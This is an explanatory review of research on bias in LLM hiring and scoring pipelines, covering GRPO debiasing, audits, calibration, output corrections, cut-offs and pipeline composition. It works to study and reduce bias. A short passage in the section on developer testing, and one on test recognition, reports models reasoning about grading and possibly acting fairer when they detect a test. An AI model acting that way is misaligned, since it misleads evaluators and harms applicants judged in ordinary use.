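If four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages $A_i$ are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The least biased answer gets a positive signal even if all four are bad. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) argue in *BiasGRPO* that this makes GRPO a good fit for bias, which has no single correct answer. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 produce the same advantages, so a tiny error by the reward model can count as much as a real difference.

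### Two experiments with GRPO

Reddy and colleagues compared the three methods on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters that had not gone through preference training. They used 20,999 prompts, which included questions designed to provoke bias, the openings of social media comments, and questions whose accompanying text did not contain the answer. To build the reward model, they had three LLMs pick the most and least biased sentence from sets of four, then trained a small classifier on the resulting scores. The classifier's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with an established measure of attacks on identity, which is only moderate agreement but higher than the next-best classifier's 0.38.

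| Test | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD: toxicity of text about different groups (lower is better) | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| RealToxicityPrompts: toxicity of continuations (lower is better) | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| BBQ: unanswerable questions where the model chose "cannot tell" | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| TruthfulQA: questions about common misconceptions | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

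GRPO roughly halved toxicity on BOLD. Generating eight answers per prompt instead of four raised its BBQ score to 37.8%, only slightly better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three answers. BBQ also supplied some of the sentences for the reward model, so it isn't a fully independent test. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO again did best on the other tests, but all three methods lowered the BBQ score. They suspect that the training set had too few unanswerable questions.

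In one example from Reddy and colleagues, a prompt told the model to fill a blank in a sentence about an activist with "he" or "she", and the GRPO version wrote "the activist" instead. They regard this as desirable because the instruction forced a choice of gender. But in a decision pipeline where the software needs a grade from 1 to 5, a model that doesn't follow the required format could leave an applicant without a score.

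Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, applied GRPO to Llama 3.1 to reduce prejudice about Chinese regions, ethnic groups and occupations. LLMs wrote 3,000 to 4,000 prompts and responses in English, and researchers labelled each one neutral or discriminatory. The fairness part of the reward, $P_{\text{neutral}}$, is the probability that an answer is neutral, as estimated by a classifier trained on biased and neutral responses. The other part, $F$, measures relevance, length and fluency, and penalises copying the prompt or repeating phrases.

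$$R=\frac{w_{\text{fair}}\,P_{\text{neutral}}+w_{\text{form}}\,F}{w_{\text{fair}}+w_{\text{form}}}$$

Fairness made up a third of the total weight at the start of training and 64% at the end. The model's fairness score rose from 0.74 to 0.93, while fluency fell from 0.88 to 0.87 and relevance rose from 0.81 to 0.84. However, the fairness score appears to come from the same classifier that supplied the reward. If so, the result shows only that the model learned to score well on that classifier, and independent raters would need to judge whether its answers became fairer. Deng and Ji also compared their model only with the original Llama, so the study provides no evidence that GRPO works better than a simpler method.

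### From less biased text to less biased decisions

Neither experiment had a model make decisions about applicants. BBQ comes closest, since its questions ask which of two people fits a description, but the correct answer in this test was always that the text didn't contain enough information to tell. A model can improve its score by learning to abstain, but an employer has to choose whom to interview.

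The rewards in these studies also could not detect discrimination in a decision, because the reward model scores one answer at a time and the word "no" contains no stereotype. A polite rejection of a woman would earn the full fairness reward even if the model would have accepted a man with the same file. GRPO has a further problem with short answers. If all four sampled answers reject a file, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that file.

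A developer could adapt the methods by basing the reward on matched files, so that the model loses reward when changing only the applicant's name changes its decision. This reward alone would not depend on which decision was right, so a model that rejected everyone would avoid the penalty. The reward would also have to include accuracy on past applicants with known outcomes, and the model would learn any errors in those records.

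Improvement in text is at best weak evidence of improvement in decisions. Even two kinds of text test gave conflicting results on Llama 3.2, where toxicity fell but BBQ results got worse. When Arzaghi and colleagues reduced gender bias in models' answers about money and work, the gender gap in later predictions usually narrowed, but mostly only slightly. The résumé experiments of Karvonen and Marks are more worrying because the models' decisions changed with the name, even though their stated reasons never mentioned race or gender. The study did not test whether preference training caused this omission. But it shows that inoffensive explanations can accompany unequal decisions, and a reward for inoffensive text would not correct those decisions.

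### Signs of overcorrection in finished models

Most vendors buy models that have already gone through the provider's preference training. The fourteen-model audit by Gao and colleagues gives indirect evidence of how this training affects hiring. It used 24,024 racial pairs per model and 48,048 gender pairs on thirteen of the models, all based on about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured white names or men, negative numbers mean it favoured Black names or women, and "ns" means not statistically significant.

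| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (ns) | +0.11 (ns) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (ns) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (ns) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (ns) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (ns) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
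| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

After correction for the number of models, the racial gaps for Gemini and Grok and the gender gap for Gemma are no longer significant, but the other gaps still are. Gender follows the same pattern as race, with only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favouring men.

Gao and colleagues suggest that preference training and similar steps explain the reversal. Web text contains the preferences that employers have shown in field experiments, and a model trained only to continue such text might reproduce them. If raters then punish answers that disparage Black people or women more often than answers that disparage white people or men, training could push the model past neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account. The racial gap falls from +2.12 in GPT-3.5-turbo to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini,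 then shrinks to almost zero in GPT-5.4-mini, as though OpenAI had overcorrected and later fixed the mistake.

The audit can't establish this, because it compares finished models. The training text, model size and much else may have changed between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.4-mini, along with the preference training. The two Llama models come from the same company and were released within months of each other, but one has a racial gap of 3 points and the other has almost none. The audit also includes only one model from 2023, so it can't show whether that generation as a whole favoured white names.

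Gao and colleagues also argue that the racial and gender gaps are correlated across models, which would suggest a common cause in training, but the evidence is weak. The figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.3 across the thirteen models, and slightly below zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women but no significant racial gap. One of the measurements also looks unstable, because GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the racial comparison and 45% in the gender comparison with the same prompt.

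Another possible explanation is that the models recognized the test. The names come from two of the best-known résumé experiments in economics, and newer models' training data may have included descriptions of those experiments. This is plausible because Vohra and Ravikiran found that recent models usually identify fairness tests, although their models received four matching files at once and the models here received only one.

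A better experiment would give the same matched files to one model before and after preference training and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". Some providers of open-weight models publish both versions, so outside researchers could run it.

The small gaps in these short prompts, whatever their cause, do not guarantee similar outcomes for real groups of applicants. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) used nine LLMs to score about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. Software had redacted names and other personal details, and the prompt told the models not to judge candidates by race, gender or other protected attributes. The selection rate of the lowest-scoring racial group was still only 0.64 to 0.81 times that of the highest, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, the ratio was 0.77 between racial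 groups and almost exactly 1 between men and women. Differences in qualifications, demographic proxies in the text and the models' own biases could all have contributed, and the comparison can't separate them. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model. For that model, they found a ratio of 0.96 between racial groups and 0.93 between men and women.

### What developers test before release

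Developers publish test results in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI reports a test of "first-person fairness", meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot. The user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates whether the replies differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose the more than 600 prompts because an earlier model often gave biased answers to them, and it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

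This test could reveal that the chatbot gives different career advice to users named Ashley and Brian. But in a hiring pipeline the user is the recruiter, and the people who can lose out are the applicants whose files the model scores. A model that treats all its users alike could still score applicants unequally.

The bias section of a 2026 Anthropic system card includes parts on political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. The emphasis on politics is deliberate, since Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as the lens through which the company trains and evaluates Claude for bias. None of the three parts tests decisions about applicants. Tamkin and colleagues developed a suitable method for testing such decisions at Anthropic in 2023, using 70 decision scenarios, and other companies could use the same approach.

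*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) declines to prescribe a single fairness target for general-purpose models, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because developers can't foresee every use. It recommends that developers disclose information about the context and supply chain, and that evaluators test systems under different designs and inputs. A provider's bias score therefore can't replace a vendor's audit of its own prompt, files and cut-off.

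Even that audit needs to resemble real use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than GPT-5.5 did on a set of alignment tests, but almost never did so in simulations of ordinary use. OpenAI did not connect this to demographic bias, but if the pattern extends to hiring, a model could treat candidates more evenly in files that look like an experiment than in ordinary applications.

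## Comparisons on data with known outcomes

A matched-file audit can show that a name changed a decision, but not which decision was right. A model that ignores names but chooses candidates badly would pass the audit. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) partly addresses this by testing models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate is clearly better qualified. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of the pairs that differed in relevant qualifications. Models made more mistakes when the candidates were closely matched, which is probably common in hiring. They sometimes chose the weaker candidate and sometimes declined to choose.

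With records of what happened to real people, researchers can also measure how often a model turns down qualified people in each group and how much each remedy reduces accuracy. Employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed, so most comparisons use public data on income, credit, reoffending or online comments.

### Whether an LLM's score is a probability

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, asked 17 LLMs whether people in a US census survey earned more than $50,000 a year. The test covered 160,000 people, and each prompt listed ten facts about one person. The researchers obtained scores in two ways. In the first, they asked a multiple-choice question and used the probability that the model gave to the high-income answer. In the second, they asked the model to state a probability as a number.

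They measured two properties of the scores. The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen high earner scores above a randomly chosen low earner, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts people into ten score bands and compares the average score $\bar s_m$ in each band with the share $\bar y_m$ who really had a high income:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m-\bar s_m\big|$$

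Here $n_m$ is the number of people in band $m$ and $n$ is the total. An ECE of 0.2 means scores are off by about 20 percentage points on average.

| Model | AUC, multiple choice | ECE, multiple choice | Accuracy, multiple choice | ECE, stated number | Accuracy, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 74% | 0.05 | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 76% | 0.11 | 77% |
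| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 70% | 0.27 | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.25 | 67% |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 37% | 0.33 | 42% |

Most of the models ranked people reasonably well, but their scores were poorly calibrated. In the extreme case, Gemma 7B ranked people almost as well as GPT-4o mini, but its multiple-choice scores were so high that it predicted a high income for nearly everyone. A conventional logistic regression model had a lower AUC (0.79) but an ECE of only 0.03, though it was trained on labelled data from 1.5 million people, while the LLMs were given no labelled examples.

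Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the multiple-choice scores overconfident. The base version of Llama 3 70B was slightly underconfident, by 0.07 on average, while the tuned version was overconfident by 0.22. Tuning moved scores towards 0 or 1 even when the prompt contained too little information to justify it. Asking for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer reduced the error in most tuned models but slightly lowered their AUC.

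Cruz and colleagues also checked calibration by race. The gaps were largest in the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, which scored Black people on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. If Mixtral gave an Asian person a score of 0.60, a comparable Black person would score about 0.43 and miss a cut-off of 0.5. Closing this gap would take a separate calibration curve for each group. Some base models overestimated Black people's incomes relative to other groups', so a correction fitted to one model could do harm in another.

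*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) later tested four LLMs on more kinds of outcome, using data from 31 sources, including surveys, finance and medicine. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike in the census test, the scores were often too high for nearly everyone or too low for nearly everyone, but their order was still useful. This is easy to correct with a few labelled outcomes, by shifting the cut-off or fitting a curve.

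In the same study, when GPT-4o mini predicted different columns of the same dataset, its AUC ranged from below 0.5 to above 0.9. The choice of dataset explained only 19% of the variation in AUC. An LLM that predicts who will pass probation could therefore be useless at predicting who will stay for three years, even with the same files, so a vendor that validates a model once may not know how well it predicts other outcomes.

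Calibration is still necessary with newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) again found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models, whatever the chat format, and attributes this to the training after pretraining. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found most LLMs poorly calibrated at explaining how likely an event is. The exceptions were GPT-5.4, with a score of 0.96, and two Qwen3 models, with 0.78 and 0.70. Explaining a likelihood to a reader differs from estimating an applicant's chances, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is calibrated when it scores people.

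*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) looked for the cut-off on a 0–100 scale that best reproduced each LLM's own yes-or-no shortlist decisions, and found that a model may change a résumé's score without changing its recommendation. The paper advises employers to calibrate on their own job profiles, perhaps through small pilot studies. General-purpose LLMs also may not rank applicants especially well. On Eightfold's hiring data, Anzenberg and colleagues report an AUC of 0.77 for the best LLM and 0.85 for the model Eightfold sells.

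### Prompts, output corrections and training compared directly

Few studies test an anti-bias prompt, a correction to the outputs and a change in training on the same labelled data. The most direct comparison is *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, by Atwood and colleagues at Google. They used PaLM 2 S, a version of a 2023 Google model, to detect toxic comments in a public dataset with 405,130 training and 21,577 test examples. Human raters had labelled each comment for toxicity and the groups it mentioned.

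A false positive here is a harmless comment that the model flags as toxic. The researchers divided each group's false positive rate by the rate for the majority group. For religion, the majority group was comments mentioning Christians. They tested two kinds of classifier. The *prompted* classifier asks the LLM whether a comment is toxic and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The *embedding-based* classifier feeds the LLM's final-layer activations to a logistic regression trained on the labels.

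| Comments mentioning | Prompted classifier | Embedding-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jews | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Hindus | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Transgender people | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Black people | 1.06 | 0.90 |

Because it was trained on labels, the embedding-based classifier was better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, but it also treated comments about Muslims and Jews more unequally.

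Atwood and colleagues then wrote three prompts that told the model to be as fair as possible, to be fair about comments on religious groups, or to be fair about comments that mention Judaism or Jewish people. With prompting, the false positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews were still about 40% above the rate for Christians. The excess for Muslims was originally 89%, so the prompts may have had some effect. But each prompt either left the ratio of false positive rates high or lowered it but also reduced accuracy, and Atwood and colleagues judge the prompts' overall effect on fairness to be slight.

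The output correction worked better. It is a small additional model that reads a representation of the comment and adds a number $c(x)$ to the LLM's *logit*, another name for its log-odds:

$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{new}}(x)=\text{logit}\,p_{\text{LLM}}(x)+c(x)$$

Suppose the LLM gives a comment a 0.6 probability of being toxic, which is a logit of 0.41. A correction of −0.8 brings the logit to −0.39 and the probability to 0.40, so a cut-off of 0.5 no longer flags the comment. To learn the corrections, the researchers minimised

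$$L=\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{LLM}}\big)+\lambda D.$$

The first term measures how much the corrected predictions differ from the originals. The second is the MinDiff penalty, which grows when harmless comments about two groups receive different scores. Raising $\lambda$ makes the groups' scores more equal but changes the predictions more. None of the prompts had a comparable setting. The correction needs group labels only during fitting, whereas separate cut-offs for each group also need them afterwards.

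On the prompted classifier, this correction reduced the disparity without severely harming performance. On the embedding-based classifier, training with the MinDiff penalty generally gave a better trade-off than correcting the finished scores. This result is consistent with the proof by Hardt and colleagues that adjusting a score can match any other method, because the proof assumes the best possible score and a known group for each person, and Atwood and colleagues had neither.

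Corrections fitted on PaLM 2 S also reduced disparity when the researchers added them to the logits of the larger PaLM 2 L, though performance fell more than it had on PaLM 2 S. For this test, they represented each comment with an old, freely available text embedding instead of PaLM's activations, which made the results on PaLM 2 S only slightly worse. A vendor that switches LLMs could start from its old correction, but would need to measure the results again.

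How far this applies to hiring is uncertain. The groups are the people a comment mentions, not the people who wrote it or who lose a job because of it. A moderator can also approve any number of comments, while an employer can offer only a limited number of interviews. PaLM 2 is also several generations old. The researchers tried only a few hand-written prompts, and they suggest that larger models might respond better to them.

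### Asking a closed model for outcome and group together

Training on activations is impossible when the provider hides them. Xian and colleagues designed a method that needs only the probabilities a model gives to its answers. It rests on a mathematical result: the most accurate classifier that meets a group fairness criterion can be written as a function of a few probabilities, namely how likely each combination of outcome and group is for the person in question. If an LLM can estimate these well, the rest of the file adds nothing. For equalized odds on income and race, the method works as follows:

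1. Ask the LLM whether the person earns more than $50,000, and record the probability of each answer.
2. Ask for the person's race on the assumption that the income is high, then again on the assumption that it is low. Multiplying these answers by those from step 1 gives the probability of every combination of income and race.
3. Calibrate the combined probabilities with logistic regression on labelled people.
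4. Train a small classifier on the calibrated probabilities with an established fairness algorithm.

As a simplified example, suppose the last step selects anyone whose chance of being qualified, plus 0.1 times their chance of belonging to group B, exceeds 0.5. An applicant with a 0.45 chance of being qualified is selected if their chance of belonging to B is estimated from the file at 0.9 (0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54), but rejected if it is estimated at 0.2 (0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47). The guess about the applicant's group decides the outcome, even though nobody has recorded that group. Someone from group A whose file resembles those from B gets most of the 0.1 bonus, and changing the name on a file could change the guess. The method can therefore reduce a group disparity by creating a counterfactual gap.

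Xian and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o and three open-weight models on five datasets:

| Dataset | Outcome | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| ACSIncome (newer census data) | Income above $50,000 | Race, five categories |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race |
| BiasBios (online biographies) | One of 28 occupations | Sex |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Religions mentioned |

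They removed race and sex from the three tabular datasets, so the LLM had to infer them. For comparison, they ran the same fairness algorithms on the open-weight models' embeddings and on the original columns of the tables. They scored each method by how much accuracy it retained across different levels of fairness, with extra weight on the fairest settings.

The elicited probabilities did better than embeddings from the open-weight models, and sometimes better than the original columns. The advantage depends on having little data. On Adult, the method was best with fewer than about 1,000 training examples. It learns from only four numbers per person, while the table has 97 columns and the Llama 3.1 8B embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so the alternatives overfit with so few examples. With more examples, the method stopped improving because four numbers contain limited information. The original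 columns then did better, and with still more data the embeddings did best. An employer with outcomes for a few hundred past hires is in the range where the method looks most useful, provided those hires resemble its applicants.

The researchers repeated the experiment with only the outcome question to test whether the questions about group membership help. Results usually got worse without them, but not on COMPAS. Asking about race brought no benefit there because the LLM's answers identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 65.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The extra question was also unnecessary on BiasBios, because a person's sex could be predicted with 87.7% balanced accuracy from the probabilities of the 28 occupations alone.

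This method works with fewer closed models than its name suggests because it uses token probabilities. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that, among the proprietary models it tested, only OpenAI's returned them. Even OpenAI's interface may not provide enough information, as Indeed's engineers found with GPT-5.4. Without token probabilities, a vendor can ask the model the same question repeatedly and count the answers, or ask it to state a probability, but Xian and colleagues tested neither substitute.

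### Tuning prompts and examples against measured rates

The anti-bias prompts in the counterfactual audits were fixed instructions. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, instead searched for instructions and examples that produced nearly equal selection rates for men and women. They used four datasets on income, credit and health coverage, and tried four approaches:

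- An LLM wrote a fairness instruction, saw the selection rates it produced, and wrote another, for 100 rounds.
- Software tuned 50 artificial tokens in the model's embedding space with a fairness penalty, which requires an open-weight model.
- The prompt included examples of similar people of the same sex, with a higher share of favourable answers in the examples for one sex than for the other.
- The model predicted outcomes for 40 people at a time, compared the rates for men and women, and changed some of its own borderline answers.

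The table gives results on the Adult census data, with the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one.

| Approach and model | Accuracy, before → after | Selection-rate ratio, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised instruction, Llama 3 8B | 77% → 77% | 0.78 → 0.94 |
| Optimised instruction, Mistral 7B | 83% → 81% | 0.36 → 0.55 |
| Tuned tokens, Mistral 7B | 83% → 75% | 0.36 → 0.90 |
| Chosen examples, Mistral 7B | 83% → 80% | 0.36 → 0.93 |
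| Self-correction, Claude Sonnet | 79% → 73% | 0.50 → 0.98 |

Prompts can work much better when someone measures their effects and keeps only the best. Hand-written instructions, such as one to ignore sex completely, had inconsistent effects across models. Self-correction also worked less reliably on other data, lowering Claude's ratio from 0.77 to 0.72 on health coverage. Ordinary software can compare rates and choose borderline cases exactly, so there is little reason to leave these calculations to an LLM.

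The results probably look better than they would for new applicants. Cherepanova and colleagues chose among instructions partly by their selection rates on the test data, so some of the improvement may be luck. In one income task, chosen examples made Mistral's selection rates more equal, raising their ratio from 0.86 to 0.99, but made its error rates less equal, lowering a similar ratio from 0.89 to 0.59. The study did not compare any of these approaches with adjusting the outputs directly.

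Li and colleagues later put 16 labelled examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt and got less encouraging results. On COMPAS, random examples cut the racial gap in favourable predictions from 60.8 to 39.3 points, while examples balanced by race and outcome cut it only to 55.1. Two versions of a genetic search for good examples reduced the gap to 11.1 and 15.5 points, but F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.50. A third version had no effect. Flipping the labels of some examples, a remedy from earlier studies, gave an accuracy of only 43.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

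### Separate cut-offs in eight evaluations

Group-specific cut-offs are the standard way to adjust outputs, and their results depend heavily on the data. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used tool for this, in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, healthcare, education and a benchmark collection. Two of the eight use the same law school data. The models were logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, not LLMs, but the tool works on any model's scores.

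Narla set the cut-offs to equalise selection rates in 21 combinations of model and dataset. Where the original gap exceeded 20 percentage points, the tool narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases. With gradient boosting on the law school data, the gap fell from 35.1 points to 3.0. Where the original gap was below 5 points, the tool widened it in 3 of 4 cases. This is thin evidence that the tool harms nearly fair models, because the largest increase was from 0.9 points to 3.1, another was only 0.1 points, and two of the three involved types of business, not groups of people.

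Further checks explained the five failures among the large gaps, four of which came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, so a single decision in a group that small could determine it. When groups of fewer than 30 were excluded, the tool narrowed the gap in every COMPAS and income case. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the exclusion turned an apparent increase from 54.5 to 71.4 points into a decrease from 38.5 to 18.7.

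The fifth failure came from choosing cut-offs using the same people the model was trained on. A random forest fits its training examples almost perfectly, so its scores for them differ greatly from its scores for new people. On the student data, cut-offs chosen from training scores widened the gap from 23.5 to 36.3 points, while cut-offs chosen from the scores of people outside the training set reduced it to 0.7. The same mistake is easy to make with an LLM that a vendor has fine-tuned on past applicants.

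A ratio close to 1 can also come from a change that helps nobody. In the consumer lending data, gradient boosting originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The tool brought the ratio to 0.97, but it did so by raising predicted defaults in every income group from under 4% to about 40%, twice the true rate. Part of this rise came from the tool's setting, which gave mistakes on defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight overall. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that identifies struggling students, tested cut-offs that aimed for a 50% positive rate in every group. It notes that these cut-offs necessarily lower the true positive rate for groups that started furthest from that target.

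The tool sometimes uses the lotteries from equalized-odds theory, choosing randomly between two cut-offs, so identical runs gave different decisions until Narla fixed the random seed. An employer using such a tool would need to record the seed to explain why a particular applicant was rejected.

### What fairness cost in accuracy

Researchers can use these studies to check whether changing the model reduces accuracy less than adjusting its outputs does. The comparison by Li and colleagues is the broadest, although they tested the full set of methods only on conventional models. The table shows average results for four of those models, with the gaps between men and women in percentage points. Correlation tuning changes the training data. Adversarial training changes the objective by penalising a model if another model can infer a person's sex from its predictions. The last two methods in the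 table adjust finished predictions.

| Method | Census: accuracy | Census: selection gap | Census: true positive gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: selection gap | COMPAS: true positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 64.6% | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| Correlation tuning | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 | 65.1% | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 | 65.0% | 34.8 | 26.9 |
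| Equalizing error rates | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 | 60.9% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Changing borderline decisions | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 | 64.7% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Neither family of methods consistently performs better. Changing borderline decisions lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on the census data but did not lower it on COMPAS. Adversarial training nearly equalised selection rates on the census data but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates, and on COMPAS it widened both gaps. Correlation tuning was the safest choice in these comparisons, but it left most of the selection rate gap on the census data. A vendor that checked only selection rates would have picked one of the two methods that widened the true positive rate gap on the census data.

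The loss of accuracy also depends on the model being treated. In one of Narla's law school evaluations, separate cut-offs removed 96% to 97% of the selection gap from all three models. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points with gradient boosting and 14.8 with logistic regression, but by only 1.0 with a random forest. Some of these losses did not come from the fairness constraint, because the tool also switched from ordinary accuracy to an average that gives both outcomes equal weight, however common they are. Narla did not test the same change of cut-off without a fairness constraint, which would have separated the two effects.

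Accuracy over all applicants is a poor measure for a shortlist. It counts a correct rejection as much as a correct selection, so a model can score well by rejecting most applicants when few are qualified. An employer with 70 interviews to offer needs to know how many of the 70 people each method selects are qualified, and how many qualified people from each group it leaves out.

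## Experiments on multi-stage pipelines and shortlists

A vendor can remove all bias from its scoring model and still produce an unequal shortlist, because applicants also drop out before and after the model scores them. Most of the experiments described so far tested one decision at a time. Fewer studies examine how stages combine and whether a later stage can compensate for bias in an earlier one.

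### How small gaps multiply

Suppose a pipeline has three stages (search, scoring and recruiter review), and group B passes each one at 90% of group A's rate. B's overall selection rate, relative to A's, is then

$$0.9\times0.9\times0.9=0.729.$$

The whole pipeline would fall short of the four-fifths threshold even though each stage would meet it. If the vendor eliminated the gap at the scoring stage, the overall ratio would rise only to 0.81.

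*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proves that ratios multiply in this way for equal opportunity too. In the paper's example, 90 people from a majority group and 10 from a minority apply for two jobs, and the company interviews 20. If minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview and equally likely to be hired afterwards, the company interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and hires an expected 1.5 and 0.5. If it applies the same advantage at the hiring stage instead, it interviews 18 and 2, but the expected hires from each group are the same.

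The proof requires every stage to be fair to the people who could do the job. Real pipelines often break this condition because a search or résumé screen can judge people only by their files. Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job, but only 80 in A and 50 in B have résumés that show it. A screen that passes half of the good résumés in each group treats the groups equally by its own measure, but it lets through 40 capable people from A and 25 from B.

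### Fair stages that combine unfairly

In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), Dwork and Ilvento show that components that are each fair in isolation can be unfair when combined. In one example, groups A and B have the same average chance of success. Everyone in B has a 75% chance, while half of A has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to succeed. If people apply twice and need to succeed only once, 93.75% of B succeeds but only 87.5% of A.

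In a hiring pipeline, applicants have to succeed every time, and the advantage switches to A. If each stage makes a fresh decision with the same probabilities, the shares who remain are:

| Stages passed | Group A | Group B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Two | 62.5% | 56.3% | 0.90 |
| Three | 56.3% | 42.2% | 0.75 |

An auditor who tested each stage on the full pool of applicants would find no gap, yet B ends up almost as far behind as it did with three 90% stages. The gap appears because most of the people from A who survive the first stage were certain to pass. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components can't establish that a system is fair, or that it is unfair, since biased components can offset each other.

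Unfairness can arise before anyone applies. Dwork and Ilvento describe a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser competing for the same space on a web page. Suppose the job advertiser bids equally for two equally qualified people, but the other advertiser outbids it 80% of the time for the first person and 20% of the time for the second. The first person then sees the job advertisement a fifth as often as the job advertiser intended, and the second sees it four fifths as often. The employer's software would never process an application from someone who didn't see the advertisement.

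Shortlists create a further problem because a candidate's chances depend on who else is on the list. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being shortlisted, and the recruiter hires the best person on the list. If the software always lists Ana with a stronger candidate and Ben with only weaker ones, Ben gets the job half the time and Ana never does. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, prove that this kind of unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, even if each stage treats similar people alike. They propose giving similar candidates similar chances both of making the list and of facing each kind of competition.

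### Bias at the search stage

Seshadri and colleagues measured the search stage of their test pipeline separately from the LLM summaries that follow it. For the search, they tested four embedding models on 525 synthetic and 1,175 public résumés, with 154 real job advertisements. They added first names that signalled Black or white men or women.

They used two measures. *Non-uniformity* is how often the top 5% or 10% of results contain the four groups in unequal proportions, according to a statistical test. Every résumé appears in a version for each group, so an unbiased search should return about equal numbers. *Exclusion* is the share of the top $n$ résumés that drop out when the name changes:

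$$\text{exclusion}_n=\frac{\text{top-}n\text{ résumés that rank below }n\text{ after the edit}}{n}$$

Non-uniformity reached 55% in the worst case, but this measure depends heavily on sample size. The average across models rose from 3.7% for single advertisements to 30.7% when the researchers pooled results by occupation, largely because a bigger sample makes the same imbalance easier to detect. The models also favoured different groups. With Cohere's model, white women were the largest group in the top 10% in 48% of cases and Black men in 4%. With Mistral's, white men were the largest group in 73% of cases and white women in 5%. A vendor that switched between these search models would therefore change which applicants its pipeline favoured.

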